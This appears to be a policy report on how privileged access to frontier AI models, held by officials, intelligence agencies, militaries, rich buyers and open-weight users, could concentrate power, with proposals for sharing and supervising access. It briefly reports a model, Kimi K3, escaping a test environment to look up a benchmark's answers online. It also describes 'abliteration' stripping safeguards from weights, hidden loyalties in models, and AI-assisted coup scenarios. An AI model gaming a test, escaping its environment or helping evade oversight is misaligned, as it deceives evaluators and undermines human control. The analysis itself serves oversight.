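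13 / 51 ≈ 25% of the time.

With a 30-day stage, the figure would be 59%. A security firm that Anthropic and the government turned down for the highest level of cyber access would always be behind, because the public may never get that version.

The checks on him are weak, mainly because the usual ones are designed to detect misuse of a model, and he has not used it. The June order gives a rejected company no right enforceable in court, although the company might be able to sue under other laws. Developers would know which names he turned down, but they may be reluctant to complain to the people who will review their next model. Each developer sees only its own list, so a pattern across several companies may be visible only to the government. His colleagues are a better check, since the process involves the NSA, the Treasury and other agencies, and any of their staff could object or talk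 to a reporter.

He could use his position to trade favours but not to seize power, because he commands no troops and the president can dismiss him. The president would gain more from the arrangement, especially in a slow takeover that depends on keeping business owners and broadcasters friendly. Presidents can already reward friends with contracts and tariff exemptions, so a few weeks' early access to a model adds only a little. It would add much more if everyone else had to wait longer or if each new model improved more on the last.

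Unlike a contract, access to a hacking model also affects who can defend themselves. Suppose the official keeps rejecting the firm that protects an opposition newspaper but approves a company loyal to the president. The company can then find flaws in the newspaper's systems that the firm has missed, and a friendly minister can exploit them. The official has given the company this advantage without using the model. The developer's logs might show what the company did with the model, but an investigator would also need the government's records to learn why the firm was denied access.

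## Military and intelligence customers

Soldiers and intelligence analysts use models every day, while an official who decides which companies get a model may never use it. In operational government use, unlike testing, the state relies on a model for its own work, such as planning troop movements, sorting intercepted messages or breaking into a foreign network.

Public evidence from 2026 suggests that most military users get models later than the public, with at least one important exception, but face fewer limits on how they use them. The evidence doesn't show that military and intelligence customers have more capable models.

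### What the government runs

The most widely used system is GenAI.mil, a website where staff of the Defense Department (which the Trump administration calls the Department of War) can use commercial AI models. It opened in December 2025 with a special version of Google's Gemini, according to Lopez's *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options*. On 31 August 2026 the Pentagon added ChatGPT Mil and a version of xAI's Grok. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reports that more than 3 million service members, civilian employees and contractors are eligible, and that all three products are approved for sensitive but unclassified data. About 1.7 million people were using the site by September, according to *Pentagon gives 3 million workers access to special ChatGPT and Grok versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

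Most of this is office work. The Pentagon expects ChatGPT Mil to help with planning, policy, logistics and administration, and officials don't want to use the site's models for combat, according to Nextgov/FCW's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026).

More sensitive work happens on classified networks. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026) reported that on 1 May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies to put their AI on networks for secret data and on its most highly classified systems. The eight were Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, Oracle, the start-up Reflection, and SpaceX, which now includes xAI. The Pentagon gave no dates for when the models would be available.

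Anthropic was not among the eight, although Claude was already running on classified networks as part of Maven, a military toolkit from the software company Palantir. American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. Since March 2025 the Pentagon has also had Claude Gov, a set of models for national security work, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

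### More capable, earlier or less restricted

Government versions seem to differ from commercial ones mainly in their security and limits, but looser limits can make a model much more useful for a particular job. In 2025 the U.S. Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the commercial version of Claude, which refused some requests from agency staff. Anthropic then worked with the government to make the model usable for the agency's work.

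Most military models are probably older than the public ones because they need security approval. OpenAI announced on 9 February that it was bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil. In June it expected to launch in early July, but the launch came at the end of August, 203 days after the announcement. A former defence official told Nextgov/FCW that one agency builds a secure computing environment while the NSA looks for ways that attackers could get in or the model could get out.

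The officials who spoke to Nextgov/FCW did not name the version behind ChatGPT Mil. If it was GPT-5.6, military staff got it 53 days after the public. If it was the version OpenAI was selling in February, it was at least two releases behind, because GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 had come out since. OpenAI published the system card for GPT-6 Astra three days later.

Later versions may arrive faster now that the environment exists, but there will still be a delay because cloud companies and the Pentagon test each new Claude model before approving it for operational use. Government security teams on GovCloud waited three weeks longer than other partners for Claude Mythos 5.2.

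The important exception is the NSA, which was reportedly using Claude Mythos Preview by 1 May, more than five weeks before the public got Claude Fable 5. The NSA hacks foreign systems, so the model's hacking ability was the one it could use most.

The commercial Claude has safeguards that can intervene, but Claude Gov only records a risk score for each prompt, which Anthropic cannot see. As of January 2026, Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon also allowed offensive hacking, the analysis of foreign intelligence and some intelligence collection.

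### What the contracts allow

In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" into every contract for AI services. From what is public, the companies' terms still differ. OpenAI published extracts from its contract for classified work in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026). Google's terms are public only through reporting by The Information, quoted in eWeek's *Google’s New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over ‘Irreparable Damage’*. Almost nothing is public about xAI's terms.

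| Company | Permitted use | Surveillance and weapons | Who can see or stop a use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (January 2026) | Many national security uses | Bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare | The government; Anthropic cannot see prompts or shut down the model |
| OpenAI (February 2026, amended in March) | "All lawful purposes" | No intentional surveillance of Americans at home; no independent control of autonomous weapons where law or policy requires a human | OpenAI runs its own filters, has security-cleared staff involved and can end the contract over a violation |
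| Google (April 2026, as reported) | "Any lawful government purpose" | The system "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight | The government; Google has no veto and must adjust its filters on request |
| xAI (2026) | "Lawful operational use" | Not public | Not public |

Restricting use to "lawful" purposes rules out less than it seems to. In her July 2026 *Letter to DoD re AI contracts*, Senator Elizabeth Warren pointed out that no law forbids the Pentagon from using lethal autonomous weapons in warfare. A Pentagon directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, and Warren asked how the department decides what is appropriate. She also noted that the Pentagon regularly buys large commercial datasets that include Americans' personal data.

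OpenAI's March amendment forbids deliberately tracking Americans with data the government has bought. But the words "intentionally" and "deliberate" may allow an agency to analyse Americans' messages that it picked up while watching foreigners. OpenAI argues that later changes in law or policy could not loosen its contract, because the contract refers to the rules as they stand today. The published wording only partly supports this. It gives a date for the directive on testing weapons, but not for the "law, regulation, or Department policy" that the clause on controlling them depends on. The full contract might settle the matter, but neither side would release it in March, according to The Intercept (2026).

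Google's terms are weaker. Alex Turner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, called them "aspirational language with no legal restrictions", according to Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026). The Next Web reported that Google also cannot monitor how the military uses its models on classified networks.

Anthropic had the firmest contract wording but no technical means of enforcing it, while OpenAI accepted much broader wording but kept control of its filters. OpenAI's approach is probably the stronger check on an ordinary analyst because, unlike a contract clause, a filter can block a request. But the filter has to detect the problem first, and an analyst might ask which phones were near two addresses on a certain evening without mentioning that the phones belonged to Americans at a political meeting.

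### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic and the Pentagon had a good working relationship until late 2025. In July 2025, the company won a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. When the two sides discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil that autumn, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to remove all its limits. Anthropic agreed to remove most of them but kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

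Anthropic gave different reasons for its bans on weapons and surveillance uses. It thought Claude was not yet reliable enough to control lethal weapons, given how serious a mistake could be. It also thought AI made new kinds of surveillance possible that existing law did not anticipate, so a use could be legal and still do great harm. Better models would weaken the argument about weapons but strengthen the one about surveillance.

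Hegseth told Anthropic's leaders on 24 February 2026 that their concerns were understandable, but that no supplier would have a veto over the Pentagon. He gave them three days to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If they refused, he would label Anthropic a supply chain risk, a category Congress created to keep saboteurs out of military technology, or might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without its usage limits.

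Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, but gave departments such as the Pentagon six months to phase them out. Hegseth announced the label and told military contractors to end all business with Anthropic. OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon the same day.

The Pentagon set out its reasons in a four-page memo by Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. He wrote that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during an operation, that the company wanted a role in approving operations, and that it had become hostile in the press. He later said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of the bans. If so, that was a serious problem, because a commander under attack can't wait for a company's approval.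 Thayer (2026) argues more broadly in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that the military cannot plan with confidence if a vital supplier reserves control over lawful uses.

On 27 August a federal judge in California rejected the claim about disabling Claude, finding that Anthropic cannot access, change or shut down a model once it is running on the Pentagon's systems. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than other AI models whose workings nobody can fully inspect. The judge ruled that officials had unlawfully punished the company for criticising them, without first giving it a chance to respond. She noted that Hegseth had threatened to treat Anthropic as essential to national security only days before he called it a danger. The day after the formal designation, Michael was still negotiating a contract and wrote to Anthropic that "we are very close here".

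A second case had the opposite result. The Pentagon had also excluded Claude under a 2018 procurement law, and on 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld that decision by two votes to one. The majority found "ample support" for the view that Claude posed a security risk, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to reconsider, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before* (Morse, 2026) argued on 20 November that the court would probably agree to rehear the case. Unless the full court overturns the ruling, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems.

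The Pentagon has a strong argument that elected leaders, not a company, should decide how the military fights. A limit in one supplier's contract was consistent with that, because the government could still buy from someone else and did so within a day. The label ended a contract and also showed other developers what could happen to them if they refused. It was also hard to reconcile with the government's continued interest in Anthropic's models, since the NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, was reportedly using Mythos Preview within two months.

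### An older model with private data

An intelligence agency's data and freedom from outside monitoring may matter more than the quality of its model. Suppose an agency and a company both want to find the few hundred people who hold an opposition movement together. The agency's model is six months behind the public one, but it has phone locations, payments and messages for 10 million people, and no outsider monitors how it uses the model. The company has the newest model but no such data, and its supplier monitors what it does.

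Suppose the agency's model reads 10,000 tokens of records about each person. At $20 per million tokens, which is Gemini 4 Carbon's price for output and probably too high for reading, the cost is

10,000,000 × 10,000 / 1,000,000 × $20 = $2 million.

If human analysts took 15 minutes per person, the same job would take them 2.5 million hours, or a year's work for about 1,250 analysts. With the model, the agency needs only a handful of people, which means far fewer could object. Each step is easy enough for an older model. The company's model could reason better about the records, but it can't work out who met whom last Tuesday without access to them.

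The older model would make more mistakes. If it wrongly flagged 1% of the 10 million, the agency would have 100,000 innocent people on its list. That would be a serious problem for an agency trying to catch spies, but less of one for a ruler who wanted people to be afraid of joining the opposition.

The newer model would be the bigger advantage in other tasks. If the agency had to break into a network that the company defended, a six-month lead could decide the outcome, especially after a jump in hacking ability like the one in April 2026. The opposition could also use newer models to secure its phones and messages, but that would not remove the records the agency already had. The agency's combination is more dangerous for finding and watching people.

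### Congress, courts and inspectors general

Congress can pass laws, withhold money and demand documents, but it knows little about these contracts. Warren complained that the Pentagon had told Congress almost nothing about its agreements with the eight companies except that they allowed lawful operational use. She asked for the full terms and for any plans to analyse bulk data about Americans. By late April, Congress had made little progress on a law about military AI, according to Axios, so the contracts governed much of what a law might have.

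The information that Congress does receive may also get less human attention than before. *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports* (Hale, 2026) describes officials using GenAI.mil to write reports to Congress. This could be harmless for routine reports, but a report is a weaker check if nobody who signs it has examined the facts.

Courts can act only when someone brings a case. Anthropic knew what the government had done to it and could afford to sue, but a person under secret surveillance usually doesn't know about it and so has little chance of proving it. Courts are also slow. The California ruling came six months after Trump's order, and in April the appeals court refused to suspend the label while it considered the case. The court was reluctant to manage the military's supply of AI during an active conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's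 *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. A special court that meets in secret oversees some intelligence surveillance, but agencies have generally held that they don't need a warrant to buy data on the open market.

Inspectors general, the watchdogs inside government departments, are best placed to examine a particular use because they can read classified records and report to Congress. For example, they could ask to see Claude Gov's risk scores, which Anthropic cannot do. But they usually investigate after the event, and the president can dismiss them.

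### An agency, a commander and a head of government

The head of an intelligence agency could meet most of the five conditions with an ordinary model. Rivals can buy a better model but not the agency's data, so his lead could last for years. Knowing opponents' plans, debts and affairs would clearly help in a struggle for power. Checks on his use of the model are uncertain, since most of the people who could read the agency's logs work for it. His position is the weak point, because he commands few armed people. He could use the agency's secrets to protect his job or ruin a politician, but he would need an ally with troops or high office to take control of a country.

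An army commander planning a coup would have troops, but probably no better AI than the officers who would have to stop him. They can ask the same models on GenAI.mil for advice, and because the Pentagon runs the site, his superiors could probably find out what he had asked. Giving 3 million people the same tools therefore makes a coup from inside the army somewhat harder. That protection depends on everyone keeping access during a crisis. If a defence secretary could switch off the site for units that opposed him, only the units that supported him would still have the tools.

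A head of government could combine an intelligence agency's data with a military commander's troops. A president could, for example, ask the model for a list of officials likely to resist an order to ignore a court ruling, and for the best way to pressure each one. The opposition would have none of the data and only the public version of the model, which may refuse such questions. The president's advantage would last through a three-day crisis and could also help in a takeover spread over several years.

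The contracts would probably not stop the president. Lawyers who work for the executive branch make the first judgement about what is lawful. Google could not veto the use and might never learn of it. OpenAI could cut off its service if its staff or filters detected the use, but its leaders would know that the last company to refuse the Pentagon lost its government business the next day.

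## Businesses, consumers and users of downloadable models

Public access to AI models includes several tiers. An opposition party with "the public version" of a model might have a free account that excludes the strongest model, a contract to run a thousand copies, or a downloaded file that nobody can take back. Which tier a user has depends mostly on money, although people who download models also need hardware and skill.

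### What businesses buy

A few businesses try a model before it goes on sale. During early testing of Claude Fable 5, the payments company Stripe used it to make a change throughout a codebase of 50 million lines. Anthropic says the work took a day and would have taken a whole team more than two months. IMC, a trading firm, tested how well the model analysed trades. Early access lets a firm learn what a model does well and start building on it before its competitors do, but those competitors can buy the same model at launch.

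After release, businesses pay by the token. Anthropic's *Pricing* lists Claude Fable 5.2 at $8 per million input tokens (what the model reads) and $40 per million output tokens (what it writes), down from $10 and $50 for Fable 5 in June. Anthropic charges half as much for work that can wait and twice as much for answers delivered up to 2.5 times as fast. Reusing text the model has recently read costs $0.20 per million tokens. Large customers may get a further discount.

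Anthropic also caps how much each business can use, according to its *Rate limits*. At the Start level, a business can spend $500 a month and get up to 100,000 output tokens a minute from Fable 5.2. At the Scale level, it can spend $200,000 a month and get up to 800,000 tokens a minute. Larger customers negotiate their own limits and have no monthly cap. A Start customer using the full output rate would spend $4 a minute and reach the cap in about two hours, so small customers can run many copies of the model only briefly.

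Anthropic keeps a 30-day record of how customers use its strongest models, including businesses that reach those models through another company's cloud. The records help Anthropic catch attacks spread over many requests that might each look harmless alone. The company says it won't train models on the records and will log any staff access to them. Some business customers are exempt for now.

Consumers get less privacy than businesses. On Anthropic's list of plans, only Enterprise customers can set how long the company keeps their data. Anthropic doesn't train on business data by default, but individuals must opt out to keep their conversations from being used for training. A rich customer can therefore pay for some privacy from the developer as well as more computing power.

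### What consumers get

The strongest model is missing from Anthropic's free plan, and the cheapest paid plan includes it only at extra cost.

| Plan | Models included | Weekly limit, compared with Pro | Access to Fable 5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free | Sonnet, Haiku | Limited | None |
| Pro | Opus, Sonnet, Haiku | 1× | Only with usage credits, bought separately |
| Max | Fable, Opus, Sonnet, Haiku | 5× | Up to half the weekly limit |
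| Ultra | Fable, Opus, Sonnet, Haiku | 10× | Up to half the weekly limit |

Fable also uses up the weekly limit faster than other models, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable models on your plan*. Subscribers who reach their Fable limit can buy credits or switch to a weaker model. Max and Ultra subscribers also get priority at busy times.

Anthropic gave customers who paid by the token full access to Fable 5 as soon as it launched. Pro subscribers got the model only as a temporary extra, because the company expected demand to be high and hard to predict. The last promotion including it in their plan ended on 19 July. Customers who pay by the token seem to get priority when chips are scarce.

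Some people can't get access at any price. Google, for instance, limits Gemini 4 Carbon in its search engine to adults in supported countries. Such rules can matter politically if the people they exclude live under a government that has its own model.

### What $20 and $1 million buy

A worked example shows how far apart paying customers can be. Anthropic's pricing page describes a one-hour coding session in which a model reads 50,000 tokens and writes 15,000. At Fable 5.2's prices, that session costs

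50,000 × $8 / 1,000,000 + 15,000 × $40 / 1,000,000 = $0.40 + $0.60 = $1.

The example rests on several assumptions:

- Fable 5.2 needs as many tokens for the session as Opus 5.5, the model in Anthropic's example.
- Everyone pays the standard price, with no discounts, reused text or extra charges for tools.
- The subscriber pays $20 a month for Pro. Usage credits cost the same as tokens bought through the API, and he runs one session at a time.
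- The firm has negotiated limits high enough to spend $1 million a month, and it spreads the spending evenly over 30 days, or 720 hours.

| Customer | Fable 5.2 sessions a month | Copies at once |
|---|---|---|
| Free user | 0 | 0 |
| Subscriber on the $20 plan | 0 | 0 |
| The same subscriber with another $20 in credits | 20 | 1, for 20 hours in total |
| Firm spending $1 million | 1,000,000 | About 1,389, day and night |

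The subscriber's $20 buys a month of Opus, which is good enough for most work. But the firm gets 50,000 times as much of the strongest model as the subscriber gets with his credits.

The number of copies depends on how hard each one works. In the sample session, the model writes only about four tokens a second. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* gives a speed of 52.8 tokens a second for Claude Opus 5. If Fable 5.2 wrote that fast without stopping, and read in the same proportion, each copy would cost about $12.67 an hour. The firm could then run

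$1,000,000 / (720 × $12.67) ≈ 110 copies

all month. If it saved the whole budget for a three-day crisis, it could run about 1,100. The subscriber's $20 would last one copy 95 minutes.

The firm also needs a way to use so many copies. Anthropic says Fable 5.2 could coordinate hundreds of other agents in its tests, and sometimes more than a thousand, so the firm may not need many managers. But extra copies help only with work the firm can divide among them.

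### What a downloaded model allows

Someone who downloads a model doesn't need an account, and the developer can't limit use. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) distinguishes open weights from open source, which also includes the training data and code. Developers of most well-known "open" models release only the weights. Users can change these models but can't rebuild them from scratch, so they depend on the developer for the next version.

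Forkast points out that people can run the weights of Moonshot's Kimi K3 on machines cut off from any network, so nobody outside has to know what they do with the model. This privacy protects a journalist's sources as well as a criminal's plans. It also means that nobody else will notice if the model misbehaves, as Kimi K3 did when it escaped from a test environment to look up a benchmark's answers online.

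Users can also remove the safeguards. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) mentions one method, "abliteration", which changes the weights so that the model stops refusing. Even with its safeguards in place, GLM-5.2 refused most of a set of openly malicious hacking requests but none of ten tasks that involved building exploits. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did. CAISI treats these results as a lower bound on misuse because it tested only prompts and did not change the weights.

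Moonshot tried a different safeguard with Kimi K3.1 Pro. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company removed material about cyberattacks from the training data. This should be harder to undo than a refusal, because a user who wants the missing skill has to teach it to the model. But the effect was modest. On Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws, the released model solved 81% of the tasks, compared with 90.5% for a version trained with that material and 33.3% for its predecessor, Kimi K3. The released model probably improved so much on Kimi K3 despite the cuts because skill at ordinary programming carries over to hacking.

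Users can also train a downloaded model further on any data they like, although its licence may set conditions. Willison (2026) reports in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* that an earlier Kimi licence required companies with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue to display the model's name. Such terms matter to large companies but won't stop someone planning a crime.

Finally, neither the developer nor a government can switch off copies of a model that people have already downloaded. US export controls were keeping Fable 5 offline for everyone when Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June, but they couldn't have disabled downloaded copies of GLM-5.2. Outside testers also don't need the developer's cooperation. CAISI staff downloaded the Z.ai model's weights and tested them on their own cloud servers, whereas Britain's testers had no access to Mythos 5.1 when Anthropic didn't provide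 it.

### What it takes to run one

The file is free, but the computers are not. Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* lists 2.8 trillion parameters, the same number as Kimi K3, whose weights take up 1.56 terabytes. An Nvidia H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so a model of that size needs at least

1,560 / 80 = 19.5, or 20 chips,

just to hold the weights. At the early 2025 price of $25,000 each, the chips would cost $500,000 before the owner bought servers or paid for electricity. GLM-5.2 is easier to run. It has 753 billion parameters, and *GLM-5.2-FP8* lists single servers that can run a compressed version. Either model still needs someone who knows how to set up the hardware and keep it working.

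Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a home graphics card were a year or less behind the frontier. If that still holds, a person with a gaming computer can privately run a model as good as the best models of late 2025.

Most organisations would probably find it easier to pay a hosting company. One host, Fireworks, was processing more than 40 trillion tokens a day by August 2026, about twice what OpenAI's API had handled in late March, according to Cloutier and colleagues. Hosting can also be cheap. *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* reports that Z.ai's own service offered coding ability similar to Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5 for as little as a quarter of the cost, although CAISI's tests put GLM-5.2 well behind both. But a hosting company can read its customers' requests and close their accounts, so customers give up some of the privacy and independence of running the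 model themselves. They can still use the same weights through another host, which Anthropic's customers can't do with Fable.

### Open weights as a counterweight

Davidson and colleagues' point that people with similar abilities can keep one another in check also supports open weights. When developers publish strong models, a company or government can get only so far ahead of everyone else, and it can't win by cutting off its opponents' access because they have their own copies.

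Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares this with the history of the web. Raffi Krikorian, technology chief of Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, writes that one company once tried to own "the front door to the web" and an open community stopped it. He cites a New Zealand broadcaster that builds speech models for the Māori language and a Swiss public consortium that released its model's weights, data and training code. These projects show that small groups can own AI that suits their needs. They are weaker evidence about a struggle for power, because neither group was competing against an opponent with a frontier model.

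Open-weight models lag behind closed ones, which limits how much they can help. By Raschka's measure, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind the best public closed model on 3 December, and it was further behind the models companies were using internally. Even a lag of a few months can mean a large difference in one skill. In July, CAISI scored GLM-5.2 at 21% on ExploitBench, compared with 57% for Mythos Preview, which had come out only ten weeks before GLM-5.2.

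The supply of open-weight models also depends on a few companies. Kyle Chan, quoted in Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*, argues that publishing weights lets a company like Moonshot gain influence without the hardware to serve every user. American export controls on chips add to that shortage of hardware. If Moonshot gets enough chips to serve everyone, it will have less reason to publish its weights. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, has alleged that Moonshot covertly used Fable's answers to train Kimi K3. If he is right, Anthropic could widen the lag by blocking such copying or by keeping its best models to itself.

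Concentrated computing power is a more serious objection. Everyone can download the same file, but a company with 100,000 chips can hold 5,000 copies of Kimi K3 in memory, while an activist with one chip can't load it at all. Publishing weights narrows the gap in the quality of the models people use, but not in how much people can use them. That may be enough for a task that needs one good answer, such as how to challenge an unlawful order, but it isn't enough for reading every document an industry publishes or talking to millions of voters.

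Open weights also spread the ability to do harm. Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could turn Firefox's security fixes into working exploits after Mozilla had published the fixes but before users received them. It did this for six Firefox releases, at about $1,000 per exploit, and each exploit needed only one click from the victim. A criminal gang could afford that, and so could a government that wanted to read a dissident's messages without asking an AI company for help. Widespread attacks might also persuade officials to limit strong models to a few trusted organisations. According to Mozilla, Washington debated a ban on open weights in the summer of 2026 and decided against one.

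A published model could also have a hidden loyalty to its maker. Having the weights makes it easier to look for one, but the search is still difficult and most users won't try. NIST has assigned its testing centre to look for such backdoors in the models of America's adversaries.

Open weights protect users fairly well against being cut off and against a public model that refuses to help the defenders of a constitution. They protect less well against an opponent with a newer model, and do little against one with far more chips or private data.

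### A rich private buyer

Suppose a billionaire spends $1 million a month on Fable 5.2 to get a tax abolished. The campaign to keep the tax can buy the same model, so his advantage is in how much he can use it. If a conversation with a voter takes 20,000 input tokens and 4,000 output tokens, it costs 32 cents, and his budget pays for about 3 million conversations a month. AI is good at persuading people who know they are hearing an argument and agree to listen, but he would still have to find 3 million people willing to talk to his chatbot.

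His opponents could get equal access the next day if they had the money. If they can't raise it, his advantage could last for years, far longer than most leads in model quality. Anthropic would have 30 days of records and might notice millions of conversations with the same purpose. He could avoid this monitoring by running Kimi K3.1 Pro on his own chips, but he would have to use a somewhat weaker model and build a small data centre.

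He has no official position, so he can pay for advertisements and lawyers and make donations, but he can't pass the law himself. Rich people could already hire large staffs for such campaigns, so AI mainly lets him do more with the same money and with fewer employees who could object. He becomes more dangerous if he owns a television channel or has an ally in office who can change the law once public opinion shifts.

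### An opposition group with public tools

An opposition party with 30 staff might face a president who is trying to stay in office after losing an election. The president has a model without safeguards and an intelligence agency's data, while the party has a few subscriptions and a modest budget. The party has no lead over the president, so it doesn't meet the first condition for an advantage. But it only needs to keep the president's lead from becoming too large, and public tools can help with that.

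These groups are most relevant to defence. The party can use a public model to check its own software for flaws, draft court papers and work out which officials are wavering. A hosted model might refuse the party's questions about the army, but a downloaded one without safeguards would answer them. The party's advice would be slightly worse than the president's but much better than none. The party would still lack the president's records of who has been calling whom, because no public tool provides them.

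If a party hasn't prepared before a short crisis, setting up a downloadable model can take up much of the time available. Over an ordinary 100-megabit-per-second connection, downloading a model the size of Kimi K3 takes about 35 hours, nearly half of a three-day crisis. The party would also have to find chips to run it. It would do better to arrange the chips months in advance, or to keep a smaller model on its staff's own computers.

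A party that uses a downloaded model faces checks from the president rather than from an AI company. He can't make the model stop working, but he can send police to seize the servers or order a local hosting company to close the party's account. Police couldn't raid servers abroad, but the party would lose access to them if the president shut off the internet. The party's position depends on what it already has, such as seats in parliament, lawyers and loyal officers.

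## Proposals to share or supervise privileged access

If a president had a superhuman AI adviser, parliament would be safer from the president if it had the same adviser. But each additional person with access to a strong model could misuse it or let it leak. Restricting access to a few people limits widespread misuse but increases the danger from those few, so any rule about access has to balance the two risks.

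### Software flaws under three policies

Suppose a new model can find a serious flaw in mail-server software that banks, courts and political parties use. If only the developer's staff have the model, criminals can't use it to find the flaw, but neither can anyone else outside the company. An executive who kept the flaw secret could then read a regulator's mail for months.

If 200 vetted partners have the model, several will probably examine the same software. Say five of them do, and each is 80% likely to report what it finds. If they decide independently, the chance that all five keep quiet is

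0.2⁵ ≈ 0.03%.

But each partner could also have a dishonest employee or a stolen account. If the chance of that is 1% per partner per year, the chance of at least one such failure among the 200 is

1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 87%.

Adding partners therefore makes the flaw very hard to hide and a leak very likely. But real partners are not fully independent, because they all want to stay on good terms with the developer, so hiding the flaw is easier than the first figure implies.

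If everyone has the model, no executive can count on learning something from it that nobody else knows. Criminals find a software flaw at about the same time as the software's makers, and the damage depends on how quickly people install the fix. A large bank might take a day to install it, while a rural hospital might take several months.

Davidson and colleagues compare these policies by weighing the risk of a coup against the risk that terrorists or foreign adversaries get a dangerous capability. They consider a single holder by far the worst arrangement for coup risk. Denying the capability to everyone is safe only if nobody can bypass the safeguards, because the first person to do so would become the single holder. For dangerous capabilities, they prefer a limited number of independent holders who watch one another, and they would give different capabilities to different groups.

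| Ability | Who should have it, according to Davidson and colleagues |
|---|---|
| Weapons research | Few people, under the oversight of several government bodies |
| Hacking | People who secure critical systems first, then a wider group |
| AI research | Employees from several teams, auditors and public testing bodies |
| Strategy and political advice | The public where possible; otherwise company boards and staff, auditors, all political parties and foreign governments |

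A single model usually has several of these abilities. When Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview because of its hacking skill, it also withheld any help the model could give a campaign manager. Following the table would require safeguards that block one subject without blocking the others, as Anthropic's classifiers on Claude Fable 5 were meant to do.

### Which conditions the proposals address

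Eight proposals come up most often or follow directly from the problems with particular tiers. Each weakens at least one of the five conditions for an advantage in power.

| Proposal | Condition it would weaken or remove |
|---|---|
| Sharing top models with legislatures, courts and auditors | Lead |
| Rules and logs for internal use | Freedom from checks |
| Limits on reduced-safeguard versions | Freedom from checks |
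| Disclosure of unreleased models | Freedom from checks; also duration, if rivals react |
| A cap on the calendar lag | Duration |
| Published criteria for choosing partners | Freedom from checks, for whoever does the choosing |
| Buying from several suppliers | Position, for a supplier the state depends on |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Freedom from checks |

None of the eight proposals makes a model less relevant to a struggle for power or takes away a president's office or troops. To address this, Davidson and colleagues suggest rules on military command, such as requiring several officials to approve orders to large groups of autonomous weapons.

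### Giving legislatures and courts the same model

Davidson and colleagues want trusted outsiders to have the same level of access as the head of state and the developer's executives. A parliament could get this access through an office with staff from every major party, which would run the model in a secure building and answer members' questions. Judges, whose needs are different, could use the model to check a ministry's technical evidence. Davidson and colleagues suggest that a court could also veto unlawful orders to autonomous weapons.

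The office would need guaranteed computing power as well as permission to use the model, because a parliament that can run 400 copies would get much less use from it than a president who can run 40,000. The scheme could fail if the president's party controls parliament and leaves the office unstaffed. It could also let outsiders reach the model, as a contractor's access to Mythos Preview reportedly did, and a parliament may be no better protected than a contractor.

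Where sharing a model is too dangerous, Davidson and colleagues would instead share the logs and transcripts of its use with several outside bodies. This is safer, but it only lets those bodies see how the model is used, not use it themselves. An opposition party that can read what the president asked his AI adviser still has no such adviser of its own, and it may read the answer after he has acted on it.

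### Rules and logs inside the developer

A developer can train a model to refuse certain requests from its own staff. Davidson and colleagues suggest that a company's AI should not help executives weaken the board's oversight of them, and that AI in government should serve an institution's official purpose rather than a party or politician. They also suggest that models used for research should refuse to help anyone bypass the company's security or build a secret loyalty into a model.

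A model's refusals won't catch every plot, because much of what a plotter needs is legal. For example, a chief executive who wants a law against his competitors would be asking for help with lobbying. So the paper recommends logging requests and later reviewing them against each person's duties. A request for flaws in a regulator's mail server would stand out if it came from someone in marketing. Projects that use more computing power would need approval from more people. Models could also alert independent outsiders if someone asked for help with a coup.

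These measures take staff time, and the logs would contain trade secrets. Automatic alerts would produce false alarms, including some triggered by the legitimate work of novelists and historians. The bigger weakness is that a chief executive's subordinates might be the only people who read the logs. Sending copies to the board and an outside auditor would fix that, provided the chief executive could not choose the auditor.

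Someone also has to decide what an ambiguous rule means. If the model follows the intentions of the rule's author, the author gains hidden power. If it defers to a committee, the committee could misuse that deference to stage its own coup. If it relies on its own reading of the text, someone may find a loophole. Davidson and colleagues don't choose between these options, but they recommend testing rules against very many unusual cases before anyone relies on them.

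### Models without safeguards

Reduced-safeguard versions need stricter controls because they don't refuse requests. The simplest measure is to make fewer of them. For the rest, a developer could allow use only through an API that records everything, and require several people to approve each request for access. Davidson and colleagues argue that these controls should hold even against the most senior executives, who are most able to demand an exception.

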